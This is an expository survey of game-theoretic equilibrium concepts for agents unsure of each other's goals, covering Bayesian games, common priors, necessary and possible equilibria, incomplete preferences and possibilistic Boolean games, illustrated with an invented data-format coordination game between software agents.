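# Equilibrium concepts for agents that are uncertain about each other's objectives

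## Games in which the players' goals are not fully known

Game theory is the study of situations in which several agents each make a choice and the result for each depends on everyone's choices. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent would gain by switching alone. Whether a switch is a gain depends on what the agent wants, so testing for an equilibrium requires knowing every agent's goals. Often nobody knows them all, and since the 1960s economists, and later computer scientists, have studied how equilibrium applies when each agent is known only to have one of several possible goals.

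De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling Incomplete Information in Boolean Games using Possibilistic Logic*, point out that agents may not know each other's goals because they conceal them on purpose or have had no chance to exchange them. This uncertainty can remain even between agents who have known each other for a long time. In their example, Alice and Bob have been married for ages, but Alice is still not sure whether Bob would rather go to the theatre with her or to a sports game on his own.

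### Equilibrium when the goals are known

A game consists of a list of agents, the actions available to each, and a utility function for each. An agent's utility function assigns a number, the payoff, to every combination of actions, with higher numbers for combinations the agent prefers. A *profile* specifies one action, or one strategy, for each agent. A strategy can be a single action or a plan to choose among actions at random with certain probabilities.

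In a game with two agents, let u₁(a, b) be agent 1's payoff when it chooses a and agent 2 chooses b. Then a is a *best response* to b if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative action a′. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every agent plays a best response to the others. If agents randomise, best responses are defined using expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A Nash equilibrium is *pure* if no agent randomises.

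The format game is an artificial example. Two software agents from different firms exchange files, and each must choose a data format, X or Y, without seeing the other's choice. An agent can have one of three goals. In each table, the rows are the agent's own choice, the columns are the other agent's choice, and the numbers are the agent's own payoffs.

An agent with the goal MATCH needs the formats to agree and likes X better than Y:

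| MATCH | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses X | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses Y | 0 | 1 |

An agent with the goal PREFER-X gets something from X even when it is alone with it, and nothing from Y:

| PREFER-X | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses X | 2 | 1 |
| Chooses Y | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the goal DIFFER wants the formats to clash. A firm that would like to make it hard for customers to move their data to a competitor might deploy one:

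| DIFFER | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses X | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses Y | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that both agents have the goal MATCH, and that everyone knows it. There are two pure equilibria, one in which both agents choose X and one in which both choose Y. The second is worse for both agents, but neither can improve on it alone, since an agent that switches to X by itself drops from 1 to 0. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each agent chooses X with probability 1/3. X and Y then give each agent the same expected payoff of 2/3, so neither gains by changing its probabilities, although both would do better in either pure equilibrium.

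If agent 2 instead has the goal PREFER-X and agent 1 is unchanged, both choosing Y is no longer an equilibrium, because agent 2 can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching to X. Only agent 2's goal has changed, and an observer who sees both agents choose Y may well have no way of knowing that goal.

### Goal assignments and candidate sets

A *goal assignment* gives each agent one utility function. Together with the available actions, it determines a complete game and that game's equilibria. The *candidate set* contains the goal assignments that the evidence has not ruled out. In the format game, the small candidate set has four assignments, because each agent can be MATCH or PREFER-X. The large candidate set has six, because agent 2 can also be DIFFER.

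A candidate set contains whole assignments of goals, so evidence can rule out a combination without ruling out any single goal. For example, if somebody learned that the two firms had bought the same product with the same settings, only two of the four assignments in the small set would remain, the ones in which the goals agree. A candidate set also contains no probabilities. The large set allows agent 2 to be DIFFER but does not specify how likely that is. Without probabilities, one can still ask whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium under every assignment in the set (a *necessary equilibrium*) or under at least one (a *possible equilibrium*).

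### Who is ignorant, and of what

It matters who lacks the information. Suppose an outside auditor reads the logs, sees that both agents keep choosing Y, and wants to know whether this will last. If the agents know each other's goals, they are playing an ordinary game, and the auditor cannot tell which of several games it is. The auditor's uncertainty limits what the auditor can conclude but does not affect what the agents do.

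Most of the literature deals instead with agents that know their own goals but are unsure about the others'. Here the uncertainty affects an agent's choice. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, explained that player 1 has to think about player 2's payoffs because they are an important determinant of how player 2 will behave. In the format game they matter in no other way, since agent 1's payoff depends only on the two actions and agent 1's own goal.

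Let q be agent 1's estimate of the probability that agent 2 chooses X. A MATCH agent expects 2q from X and 1 − q from Y, so X is a best response when q is at least 1/3. A PREFER-X agent expects 1 + q from X and 0 from Y, so it chooses X for any q. A DIFFER agent expects 1 − q from X and q from Y, so X is a best response when q is at most 1/2. Agent 1's beliefs about agent 2's goal, about agent 2's beliefs about agent 1's goal, and so on, affect its choice only through q. For example, q is 1 whether agent 1 is sure that agent 2 is a PREFER-X agent or sure that it is a MATCH agent that has settled on X, so agent 1's best response is the same in both cases.

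The argument requires agent 1's own payoff table to stay fixed, so it fails if agent 1 is unsure about its own payoffs. This happens if agent 1 cares whether agent 2 gets what it wants, or if agent 2's goal is evidence about the world. For example, agent 2's firm may favour X because it tested both formats and found that Y loses data.

Harsanyi had already considered players who don't know their own payoffs. He wrote that players may not know what physical outcome their choices will produce, what their own or others' utility functions are, or which strategies are available. He treated all of these as ignorance about payoffs. An unavailable strategy, for instance, is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the player would never use it. For example, agent 1 might work for an owner who has left it unclear whether the goal is MATCH or PREFER-X, and might assign probability r to PREFER-X.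 Averaging the two tables leaves the payoffs against X at 2 and 0. Against Y, the agent now expects r from choosing X and 1 − r from choosing Y. If r is below 1/2, it has the same best responses as a MATCH agent, and if r is above 1/2, it does better with X whatever agent 2 does. The agent can therefore use a single averaged table. Harsanyi treats parameters that no player knows in the same way, averaging them out before the strategic analysis begins. If the agent has no value for r, it can't average the two tables and needs some other rule, such as comparing the worst cases.

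### Harsanyi's lottery

Harsanyi saw infinite regress as the main obstacle to analyzing games in which players are unsure of each other's goals. Player 1's choice depends on what he expects player 2's payoffs to be, on what he thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, on what he thinks player 2 thinks he expects player 2's payoffs to be, and so on without end. If these expectations are probabilities, the theory has to work with probability distributions over probability distributions over payoff functions.

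Harsanyi replaced the original situation with a game that begins with a lottery. Each player has a *type*, which consists of everything private about him, namely his payoff function and his beliefs about the other players. Chance draws all the players' types from one joint probability distribution. Every player knows this distribution and his own type, but not the others' types. The players then all know the rules of the new game and lack only full information about one chance move, as in a card game where each holds a hidden hand. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type he might have. Each player computes the probabilities of the others' types given his own, and maximises his expected payoff. A Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game.

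For the small candidate set, suppose each agent is independently PREFER-X with probability p and MATCH otherwise, and both agents know this. PREFER-X agents choose X. If MATCH agents choose Y, each of them faces X with probability q = p, so it gets 1 − p from Y and 2p from X. Y is therefore a best response when p is at most 1/3. At p = 1/4, a MATCH agent chooses Y because it gives 3/4 and X gives only 1/2. At p = 1/2, it switches to X, which gives 1 while Y gives 1/2. The rule "always choose X" is an equilibrium for every p. The method gives definite answers, but whether MATCH agents can choose Y in equilibrium depends on the value of p, which somebody has to supply.

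### Where the prior is supposed to come from

In economics, a *common prior* is a single probability distribution over goals that all agents share and know that they share. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) defines the assumption as one distribution over the possible states that gives positive probability to every piece of information an agent might receive, and from which each agent's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule. According to Lipman, virtually all of game theory and information economics relies on this assumption.

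The common prior assumption is strong, and it is easy to write down beliefs that violate it. Suppose that agent 1, whichever goal it has, thinks that agent 2 has the same goal with probability 0.9, while agent 2, whichever goal it has, thinks that the goals agree with probability 0.1. A common prior would give a single probability that the goals agree. Averaging over agent 1's types makes that probability 0.9, but averaging over agent 2's types makes it 0.1, so no common prior exists. Each agent can still work out best responses to its own beliefs, but an analyst who wants to say how often the goals agree has to choose one agent's beliefs over the other's. Harsanyi's equivalent game exists only if the players' beliefs meet certain consistency conditions, and he credits Reinhard Selten with a different construction that also covers beliefs that fail them.

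In Lipman's example, player 1 owns an asset that is worth either 1 or 2. Player 1 gives probability 2/3 to the low value and player 2 gives it 1/3, so they value the asset at 4/3 and 5/3. At a price of 3/2, it is common knowledge that both expect to gain from trading. This cannot happen between risk-neutral traders who share a common prior.

In finite models, if agents agree about which states have probability zero, asking them about their beliefs to any finite depth cannot show that they lack a common prior. This follows from Lipman's main theorem. For any such agents and any number N, there is a model with a common prior that reproduces everything they believe about one another's beliefs up to level N. The construction makes many copies of each state and gives the agents different information about which copy is the actual one, so that a difference of opinion becomes a difference of information.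 Agreement about which states have probability zero is therefore the only part of the common prior assumption that can be tested using beliefs at finite levels. In the games considered here, this is roughly agreement on a candidate set.

The usual defence of the common prior assumption is that people with the same evidence ought to hold the same beliefs, so any remaining difference must reflect information the model omits. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept this argument for probabilities when they never accepted it for tastes. Savage's theory of rational choice, from which both notions come, gives each person their own utility function and their own probabilities.

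Another objection is that it is unclear what the prior means. Harsanyi's lottery includes a stage before the players know their types, but most real situations have no such stage. A firm, for example, does not first exist without costs and then draw them at random. Harsanyi himself calls this feature unrealistic. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, a reply to Robert Aumann's claim that equilibrium follows from the Bayesian outlook, argues that the prior stage has no meaning if the agents' present beliefs are all there is. If the stage is real, the approach is no longer Bayesian, and the assumption that everybody shares the prior is itself doubtful. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, try to rescue the assumption with local versions that suit situations with no earlier stage. Lipman reports a result, from their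 later work and Yossi Feinberg's, that a common prior amounts to the absence of common knowledge of disagreement. This gives the assumption a meaning in terms of present beliefs, but it doesn't determine which distribution two agents who have never met should use.

### Agents that work for different principals

Software agents that act for different people or firms are likely to meet without fully knowing each other's goals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such agents may not have been trained together and have to cope with unfamiliar counterparts. They expect almost all real interactions to have mixed motives, with goals that neither coincide nor conflict completely, and they list private information among the factors that lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict. With mixed motives, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees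 a certain payoff if the opponent departs from equilibrium. It does in a two-player zero-sum game, so a designer there can largely ignore who the opponent is.

Their driving experiment shows how badly coordination can fail even when the goals agree. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, compared with 31 of 40 for the models that had it. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, and the models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The game has the same structure as one between two MATCH agents, with two equilibria.

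Agents with the same goal can fix this by having one announce what it will do and the other follow, and as Hammond and colleagues observe, neither has a reason to lie. This depends on each agent knowing that they share a goal. In the large candidate set, agent 2 may be DIFFER, and a DIFFER agent does well to announce X but choose Y, because a MATCH agent that trusts the announcement will choose X.

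*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) considers principals who want their agents to play an equilibrium because it works as a self-enforcing contract. Each agent wants to do its part if it believes the others are playing the same equilibrium. The two obstacles in the title are choosing among several equilibria and choosing a prior.

The prior is in one respect easier to estimate for software than for Harsanyi's firms. Harsanyi imagined each player as a draw from a population of possible players. For a program that runs in thousands of copies, such a population exists, and somebody could count what its members do. The counts go out of date when a developer releases a new version or an owner rewrites the instructions. They also record only behaviour, which may fit several goals, even if one grants that such a system has a goal. For example, an agent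 that always chooses X against partners who choose X could be MATCH or PREFER-X.

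## Equilibrium under every candidate goal and under some candidate goal

An observer who has only a candidate set can test a profile against each goal assignment in it. Let U be the candidate set and let u = (u₁, …, uₙ) be one assignment in U. Write sᵢ for agent i's choice in a profile s, and s₋ᵢ for the choices of all the other agents. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium under u if uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative a open to agent i. There are two ways to extend this test to the whole of U:

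- s is a *necessary equilibrium* if the inequality holds for all u in U, all i and all a.
- s is a *possible equilibrium* if there exists a u in U such that the inequality holds for all i and all a.

A profile is impossible if it is not an equilibrium under any assignment in U. If U contains a single assignment, necessary and possible equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria. The definitions apply to fixed profiles, in which an agent's choice does not vary with its goal.

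The pair of concepts comes from voting theory. In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (2005), Konczak and Lang considered elections in which the organiser knows only part of some voters' rankings. A *completion* fills in all the missing comparisons without contradicting the known ones. A necessary winner wins under every completion, and a possible winner wins under at least one.

*Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (Lang, 2020) gives an example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. The candidate with the most first places wins, and tied candidates all count as winners. Voter 1 has said only that a is her favourite, and voter 2 only that she prefers b to a. Voter 3 ranks c first, a second and b third. Voter 2's favourite must be b or c. If it is c, c wins with two first places, and if it is b, all three candidates tie. So c is a necessary winner,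 while a and b are only possible winners.

Lang also states the two concepts in terms of knowledge. A necessary winner is known to win, and a possible winner is not known to lose. Similarly, calling a profile a possible equilibrium means that one can't rule it out. *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (Brill, Freeman and Conitzer, 2021) also considers a different meaning, in which a designer chooses the missing payoffs of a game and "possible" describes what the designer can bring about. The paper studies single actions rather than whole profiles.

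### The four pure profiles of the format game

In the format game, write (X, Y) for the profile in which agent 1 chooses X and agent 2 chooses Y. These are the pure equilibria under each assignment in the large candidate set, with the small set in the first four rows:

| Agent 1's goal | Agent 2's goal | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH | MATCH | (X, X) and (Y, Y) |
| MATCH | PREFER-X | (X, X) |
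| PREFER-X | MATCH | (X, X) |
| PREFER-X | PREFER-X | (X, X) |
| MATCH | DIFFER | none |
| PREFER-X | DIFFER | (X, Y) |

Reading down the last column gives the status of each profile:

| Profile | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
| (X, X) | necessary | possible |
| (Y, Y) | possible | possible |
| (X, Y) | impossible | possible |
| (Y, X) | impossible | impossible |

In the small set, (X, X) is necessary because MATCH and PREFER-X agents both do best by answering X with X. A DIFFER agent answers X with Y, so in the large set (X, X) is possible but not necessary. (Y, Y) requires both agents to be MATCH, since Y is not a best response to Y under either of the other goals. (Y, X) fails in both sets because agent 1 would have to answer X with Y, and only a DIFFER agent does that.

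The auditor who sees both agents choosing Y can now conclude only that the pattern is stable if both agents are MATCH and unstable otherwise. If the auditor also assumes that the agents are already in equilibrium, the auditor can infer from the logs that both are MATCH, but that inference depends entirely on the assumption.

A necessary equilibrium is stable once the agents reach it, but it is not a prediction that they will. In the small set, where (X, X) is necessary, an agent at (X, X) that expects the other to stay has no reason to leave, and it can see this without knowing the other's goal. Yet two MATCH agents may be stuck at (Y, Y). An equilibrium that is only possible doesn't guarantee the same stability. The two labels are also coarse. In the large set, (X, X) is an equilibrium under four of the six assignments and (Y, Y) under only one, yet both count as possible.

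### Adding and removing candidates

Suppose U is part of a larger candidate set V. A necessary equilibrium for V passes the test under every assignment in V, and so under every assignment in U. A possible equilibrium for U passes under some assignment in U, and that assignment also belongs to V. Enlarging the candidate set can therefore only remove necessary equilibria and only add possible ones. Going from the small set to the large one, (X, X) stops being necessary and (X, Y) becomes possible.

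Evidence has the opposite effect because it shrinks the set of candidate goals. In Lang's election, no candidate is certain to beat both others in head-to-head majority votes. If voter 2 adds that she prefers a to c, a is certain to beat both.

An auditor can stop investigating a profile once it is necessary or impossible, since further evidence can't change that. For (Y, Y) in the small set, it makes sense to investigate one agent at a time. If agent 2 turns out to be PREFER-X, the profile is impossible and agent 1's goal no longer matters. If agent 2 is MATCH, the auditor still has to find out agent 1's goal.

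All of this assumes that the set contains the true assignment. Somebody who did not think to include DIFFER would call (X, X) necessary, and would be wrong if agent 2's goal were DIFFER.

### Checking one agent at a time

The definition of a necessary equilibrium contains two universal quantifiers, "for all u" and "for all i", whose order makes no difference. So a profile is a necessary equilibrium exactly when each agent's choice is a best response to the others' choices under every goal that agent has somewhere in U. An observer can therefore check each agent separately. With ten agents, three candidate goals for each, and every combination of goals still possible, this takes 30 best-response tests instead of checking 59,049 games.

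Links between the agents' goals therefore do not affect which equilibria are necessary, as long as each agent's own list of candidate goals stays the same. Learning that both firms bought the same product with the same settings cuts the small set from four assignments to two, but (X, X) remains its only necessary equilibrium.

Possible equilibrium is different, because a single assignment has to work for all the agents at once. Suppose we learn that at most one of the two firms bought the product with the goal MATCH. This removes one assignment from the small set and leaves three. Either agent could still have the goal MATCH, which would make Y a best response to Y for that agent. But (Y, Y) is an equilibrium only if both agents have that goal, and no remaining assignment allows this, so (Y, Y) is not a possible equilibrium.

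If the goals are not linked, so that any candidate goal for one agent can occur with any candidate goal for another, checking each agent separately is enough to establish possibility. If each agent has a candidate goal that makes its choice a best response, the combination of these goals is in the candidate set, and the profile is an equilibrium under it. The goals are not linked in either the small set or the large set.

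However, the agents' unknown payoffs are often linked. Brill and colleagues study zero-sum games, in which one agent's payoff is always the negative of the other's, so any uncertainty about one payoff is also uncertainty about the other. They also consider symmetric games, where swapping the agents' positions swaps their payoffs. In one of these, the designer may set the payoff for playing d against a to −1, 0 or 1, and the payoff for a against d must then be the negative of that number. The game therefore has three completions, whereas filling in the two entries independently would give nine.

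In Konczak and Lang's elections the completions are unlinked, since any completion of one voter's ranking can occur with any completion of another's. But a voting rule combines all the votes into one result, so in general the result can't be checked one voter at a time, and Lang reports that deciding who is a possible or necessary winner is often computationally hard. Testing whether a given profile is an equilibrium is easier because equilibrium places a separate requirement on each agent.

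### One profile for all the games, or one for each

The claim that a single profile is an equilibrium in every candidate game is much stronger than the claim that every candidate game has an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium if the agents may randomise. The weaker claim is therefore true of any candidate set of such games, so an observer learns nothing about a particular set from it.

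The large candidate set has no necessary equilibrium. If agent 1 is MATCH and agent 2 is DIFFER, the only equilibrium is mixed, with agent 1 choosing X with probability 1/2 and agent 2 choosing X with probability 1/3. If agent 1 is PREFER-X and agent 2 is DIFFER, the only equilibrium is (X, Y), so no profile is an equilibrium in both games. Removing the MATCH-DIFFER assignment would leave five games that each have a pure equilibrium, but the set would still have no necessary equilibrium. Two PREFER-X agents have (X, X) as their only equilibrium, while a PREFER-X agent facing a DIFFER agent has only (X, Y).

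The difference matters to anyone who has to recommend a profile before learning the agents' goals. For example, an industry body that publishes one instruction for each agent needs a necessary equilibrium if it wants the agents to follow the instructions whatever their goals. Knowing that each game has some equilibrium helps the body only if it can learn the goals before choosing the instructions.

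### Agents that cannot rank all the outcomes

So far each agent has had a complete ranking, and only the observer has lacked information. An agent might also have no complete ranking. Konczak and Lang list three ways to apply a procedure designed for complete preferences to incomplete ones: run it on all the completions and collect the results, run it on a selected few, or rewrite it to accept incomplete preferences directly.

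The definition of Nash equilibrium is easy to rewrite for incomplete preferences. Suppose each agent has a strict preference relation over profiles that is transitive and never ranks a profile above itself, but may leave some pairs unranked. A profile is an equilibrium if no agent can reach a profile it strictly prefers by changing only its own choice. Bade (2005) proved in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* that the equilibria of such a game are the union of the equilibria of certain games with complete preferences derived from it. In the terms used here, the equilibria of the original game are the possible equilibria when the candidate set contains all completions of the agents' preferences.

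Suppose that a pure profile s in a finite game is an equilibrium under some completion. A completion only adds comparisons, so any deviation from s that an agent strictly preferred in the original game would also be strictly preferred in the completion. No agent has such a deviation in the completion, so s is an equilibrium of the original game.

For the converse, suppose that s is an equilibrium of the original game. For each agent, list the profiles it strictly prefers to s, then s itself, then all the rest. No profile in the last group can be strictly preferred to one in the top group, because by transitivity it would then be preferred to s and would belong in the top group too. Each group can be ordered without contradicting the agent's known preferences, because every partial order extends to a complete one. Edward Szpilrajn proved this theorem in 1930, and Andrikopoulos (2017) restates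 it in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*. Since s is an equilibrium, the top group contains none of the agent's deviations from s, so the completed ranking places s above all of them. Each agent's preferences can be completed independently, so the completions can be combined into a single game in which s is an equilibrium.

Bade also showed that, under a concavity condition, one can obtain the derived games by a simple linear procedure. Suppose that an agent judges outcomes by several criteria and prefers one outcome to another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on one. Adding up the criteria with positive weights gives a completion. In the format game, let each firm care about the scores in both the MATCH table and the PREFER-X table, with no view about how to trade them off. An agent's results are then pairs of numbers, with the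 MATCH score first:

| Two criteria | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses X | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Chooses Y | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Against X, choosing X is better on both criteria. Against Y, X is better on PREFER-X and Y is better on MATCH, so the agent can't rank the two choices. The pure equilibria are (X, X) and (Y, Y). Giving weight r to the PREFER-X score and 1 − r to the MATCH score, with r between 0 and 1, produces the same averaged table that an agent unsure of its owner's goal would use. (X, X) is an equilibrium for all weights, and (Y, Y) is an equilibrium if neither agent's r exceeds 1/2. The equilibria across all weights are therefore (X, X) and (Y, Y) again, as the theorem requires.

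These are also the possible pure equilibria of the small candidate set, but the equilibria differ when agents randomise. Suppose that agents compare lotteries by the expected score on each criterion. If the other agent chooses X with a probability below 1/3, Y has the higher expected MATCH score and X the higher expected PREFER-X score, so no mixture of X and Y is better than another on both criteria. Every profile in which each agent chooses X with a probability below 1/3 is therefore an equilibrium. The small candidate set has only one mixed possible equilibrium, in which each agent chooses X with probability 1/3. Being unable to weigh MATCH against PREFER-X corresponds to a candidate set with all the weightings in between, not just those two goals.

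Incomplete preferences tend to produce many equilibria. According to a review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, this is because deviations an agent definitely prefers are harder to find. *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences* (Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen, 2015) restates Bade's example of firms that want both profits and sales. For example, two firms might face a price of 2 minus their total output and a cost of 1 per unit. If they cared only about profit, each would produce 1/3 in equilibrium and earn 1/9. With both criteria, a firm whose rival produces t can't rank outputs between (1 − t)/2, where its profit is highest, and 1 − t, where it breaks even, because producing more raises sales and lowers profit. The equilibria then include every symmetric profile from 1/3 each to 1/2 each. At 1/2 each, the price equals the unit cost and neither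 firm makes a profit.

*Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) continues the work on completions. It uses value functions to turn each equilibrium of a game with incomplete preferences into an equilibrium of a game with ordinary numerical payoffs, and applies the method to a duopoly with two criteria.

### No ranking and an unknown ranking

Bade's theorem uses the same completions whether an agent has no ranking of two outcomes or has a ranking that nobody else knows. Konczak and Lang call the first case intrinsic incompleteness and the second epistemic incompleteness, and think that considering all completions suits the second better. But we should expect the two kinds of agent to behave differently. At (Y, Y), an agent whose ranking is unknown to others may have a reason to switch to X, and asking it could reveal this. An agent that can't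 weigh the two criteria has no reason to switch, and couldn't say which outcome it prefers if asked.

Kokkala and colleagues object to equilibrium under incomplete preferences because a player that can't compare its equilibrium strategy with some other response has no clear incentive not to deviate. The objection does not apply to profiles that are equilibria under every completion. If an agent left some deviation unranked against its current choice, then by Szpilrajn's theorem some completion would rank the deviation higher, and the profile would not be an equilibrium under that completion. So a profile is an equilibrium under every completion only if each agent ranks it above all of its own deviations. In the two-criteria format game, (X, X) has this property and (Y, Y) does not.

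With other solution concepts, even the mathematics differs. Kokkala and colleagues prefer to study *rationalizable* strategies, which are roughly those an agent can defend given what it thinks the others might rationally do. In their version, a strategy is ruled out only if some other strategy gives a strictly preferred outcome against everything the opponent might play. They prove that adding comparisons never makes a new strategy rationalizable, much as it never creates a new possible equilibrium.

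They also construct a game in which player 1 chooses a, b or c, and player 2, who has no preferences at all, chooses left or right. Player 1 prefers (a, right) to (a, left) and (a, left) to (c, left). It also prefers (b, left) to (b, right) and (b, right) to (c, right). So a is better than c against left but unranked against right, while b is better than c against right but unranked against left, and neither rules out c. Every way of completing the ranking does rule out c. If (b, left) is above (c, left), then b beats c against both choices. If (c, left) is above (b, left), the order from best to worst is (a, right), (a, left), (c, left), (b, left), (b, right), (c, right), so a beats c against both. An agent that really lacks the comparisons can therefore defend c, but an observer who knows that the agent has some complete ranking can rule c out without knowing which one it is.

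*Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (Le Roux, 2007) gives an example that fits neither description exactly. An agent wants as much money as possible. It will get 0 or 5 if it goes left and 1, 2 or 3 if it goes right, and it has no probabilities for these amounts. It can rank all the amounts, but to rank the two options it needs a further rule, such as comparing their lowest amounts or their highest.

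### Games with several moves

In a sequential game the agents move in turn, and a strategy says what an agent will do in every situation. Le Roux proved that every finite game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium if and only if the agents' preferences contain no cycles, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. One direction uses the same idea as Bade's theorem. If an agent's preferences have no cycles, they can be extended to a complete ranking. Reasoning backwards from the last moves then gives an equilibrium for the agents' complete rankings, and it remains an equilibrium when the added comparisons are removed. Conversely, an agent that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has no equilibrium choice among them, even when it is the only agent.

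*Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) studies two players with incomplete preferences who take turns moving through the states of a graph. The players' goals concern the whole course of play, such as a robot eventually delivering package 1, or delivering it before anything else. One course of play can satisfy several goals. The method adds a record of progress on the goals to each state, so two histories can be compared by their final states alone.

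In one example, two drones on a 5 × 5 grid have ten time steps to deliver three packages. When the drones share the same preferences, both prefer delivering package 1 and at least one other package to delivering any single package, and they do not rank the single packages against each other. From one starting position, drone A collects package 1, drone B collects package 3, they meet and swap, and each delivers the other's package within nine steps. This is an equilibrium because neither drone can reach an outcome it prefers.

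Kulkarni and colleagues state that with shared preferences the equilibria are exactly the strategies that lead to a most preferred reachable outcome. They prove only that such strategies are equilibria, and the converse is false. Suppose a format game is played in turns, both agents are MATCH, and agent 2 sees agent 1's choice before making its own. If agent 2's strategy is always to choose Y, agent 1 does best with Y, and agent 2 can't improve on answering Y with Y, so this is an equilibrium. Both get 1, although both could have had 2.

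They also sort outcomes into ranks. The top rank holds the outcomes to which the player prefers no other, the next rank holds those to which it prefers nothing else that remains, and so on. A strictly preferred outcome always gets a better rank, so the ranks are one completion of the player's preferences. By Bade's argument, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can improve its own rank by changing only its own strategy. There may be other equilibria, in which a player could improve its rank but only by moving to an outcome it can't compare with the current one.

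Their objection to Bade's approach is that completions exist only under strong separability conditions. This matters when the set of outcomes is infinite and one may want a completion that a well-behaved utility function can represent. With finitely many outcomes, a completion always exists.

Another version of the example gives the drones opposite preferences. Drone A prefers package 1 to either package 2 or package 3 alone, and prefers packages 2 and 3 together to either of them alone. It does not rank package 1 against packages 2 and 3 together. Drone B's preferences are the reverse, and it most prefers that A deliver nothing. B can prevent every delivery from three starting cells. From one of them, it can reach every package before A does and disable A if A comes close. Any strategy of B's that blocks every delivery forms an equilibrium with any strategy of A's, under every completion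 of A's preferences, because B gets its most preferred outcome and A delivers nothing whatever it does.

Suppose instead that A could secure either package 1 or the other two, whatever B did. If the drone has no ranking, both choices would be equilibria. If A's owner has a ranking but has not disclosed it, both are possible equilibria, but A would gain by switching from one of them unless the owner is indifferent.

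## Degrees of certainty that a profile is an equilibrium

A candidate set doesn't record how plausible each of its members is, so (X, X) is not a necessary equilibrium if agent 2 could be DIFFER, however unlikely that is. *Possibilistic Boolean Games*, by De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues, replaces the labels "necessary" and "possible" with degrees between 0 and 1 that express how certain the agents are that an outcome is a pure equilibrium.

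### Goals written as formulas

They did this for Boolean games. In a Boolean game, each agent controls some true-or-false variables. Its goals are logical formulas, which may also include other agents' variables. An outcome is a setting of all the variables. Each agent has a list of p goals in order of priority, and only the first goal that the outcome satisfies counts. In the later version by De Clercq and colleagues, an agent whose first satisfied goal is number k gets utility (p + 1 − k)/p, and an agent with no satisfied goal gets 0.

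The format game is easy to write this way. Let x₁ be true if agent 1 chooses X, and x₂ be true if agent 2 does. A MATCH agent's first goal is "x₁ and x₂", and its second is "neither x₁ nor x₂". If agent 2 is PREFER-X, its first goal is also "x₁ and x₂", but its second is "x₂". A DIFFER agent has "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" as both its first and second goal. The resulting utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 rank the outcomes in the same order as the payoff tables. This order is enough to determine the pure equilibria, but finding mixed equilibria would require the payoffs themselves.

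Writing goals as formulas saves space in larger games. A game with ten agents and three binary variables per agent has 2³⁰ outcomes, more than a billion. A payoff table needs an entry for each, whereas the formulas may fit on a page.

### Possibility and necessity

Possibility theory gives each state of the world a degree from 0, which means that the evidence rules it out, to 1, which means that nothing speaks against it. At least one state must have degree 1. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to 1. For an event A:

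- the *possibility* Π(A) is the highest degree of any state in which A happens;
- the *necessity* N(A) is 1 minus the highest degree of any state in which A does not happen.

In an example from De Clercq and colleagues, a country is unsure whether its two neighbours are armed. It assigns possibility 1 to both being armed, 0.4 to only the first being armed, 0.4 to only the second, and 0 to neither. The event "the first neighbour is armed" has possibility 1. Its necessity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because the most plausible state in which the first neighbour is unarmed has possibility 0.4. A country with no information would assign possibility 1 to all four states. The event and its opposite would then both have possibility 1 and necessity 0, whereas their probabilities would have to add up to 1.

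If an event has positive necessity, every state in which it fails has a degree below 1, so some state in which it happens must have degree 1, and the event's possibility is 1. Possibility and necessity are therefore never both strictly between 0 and 1 for the same event, and events with possibility 1 can be distinguished only by their necessity.

### How certain all the agents are

Suppose each agent i has degrees of possibility for the games that might be the real one. De Clercq and colleagues write ν for an outcome. Let E(ν) be the set of games in which ν is a pure Nash equilibrium. They define

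- poss(ν) = the minimum over all agents i of Πᵢ(E(ν));
- nec(ν) = the minimum over all agents i of Nᵢ(E(ν)).

In the format game, suppose both agents are MATCH and know their own goals. Agent 1 assigns degree 1 to agent 2 being MATCH, 0.6 to it being PREFER-X and 0.2 to it being DIFFER. Agent 2 assigns degree 1 to agent 1 being MATCH and 0.5 to it being PREFER-X.

| Profile | Necessity for agent 1 | Necessity for agent 2 | nec | poss |
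|---|---|---|---|---|
| (X, X) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (Y, Y) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (X, Y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (Y, X) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

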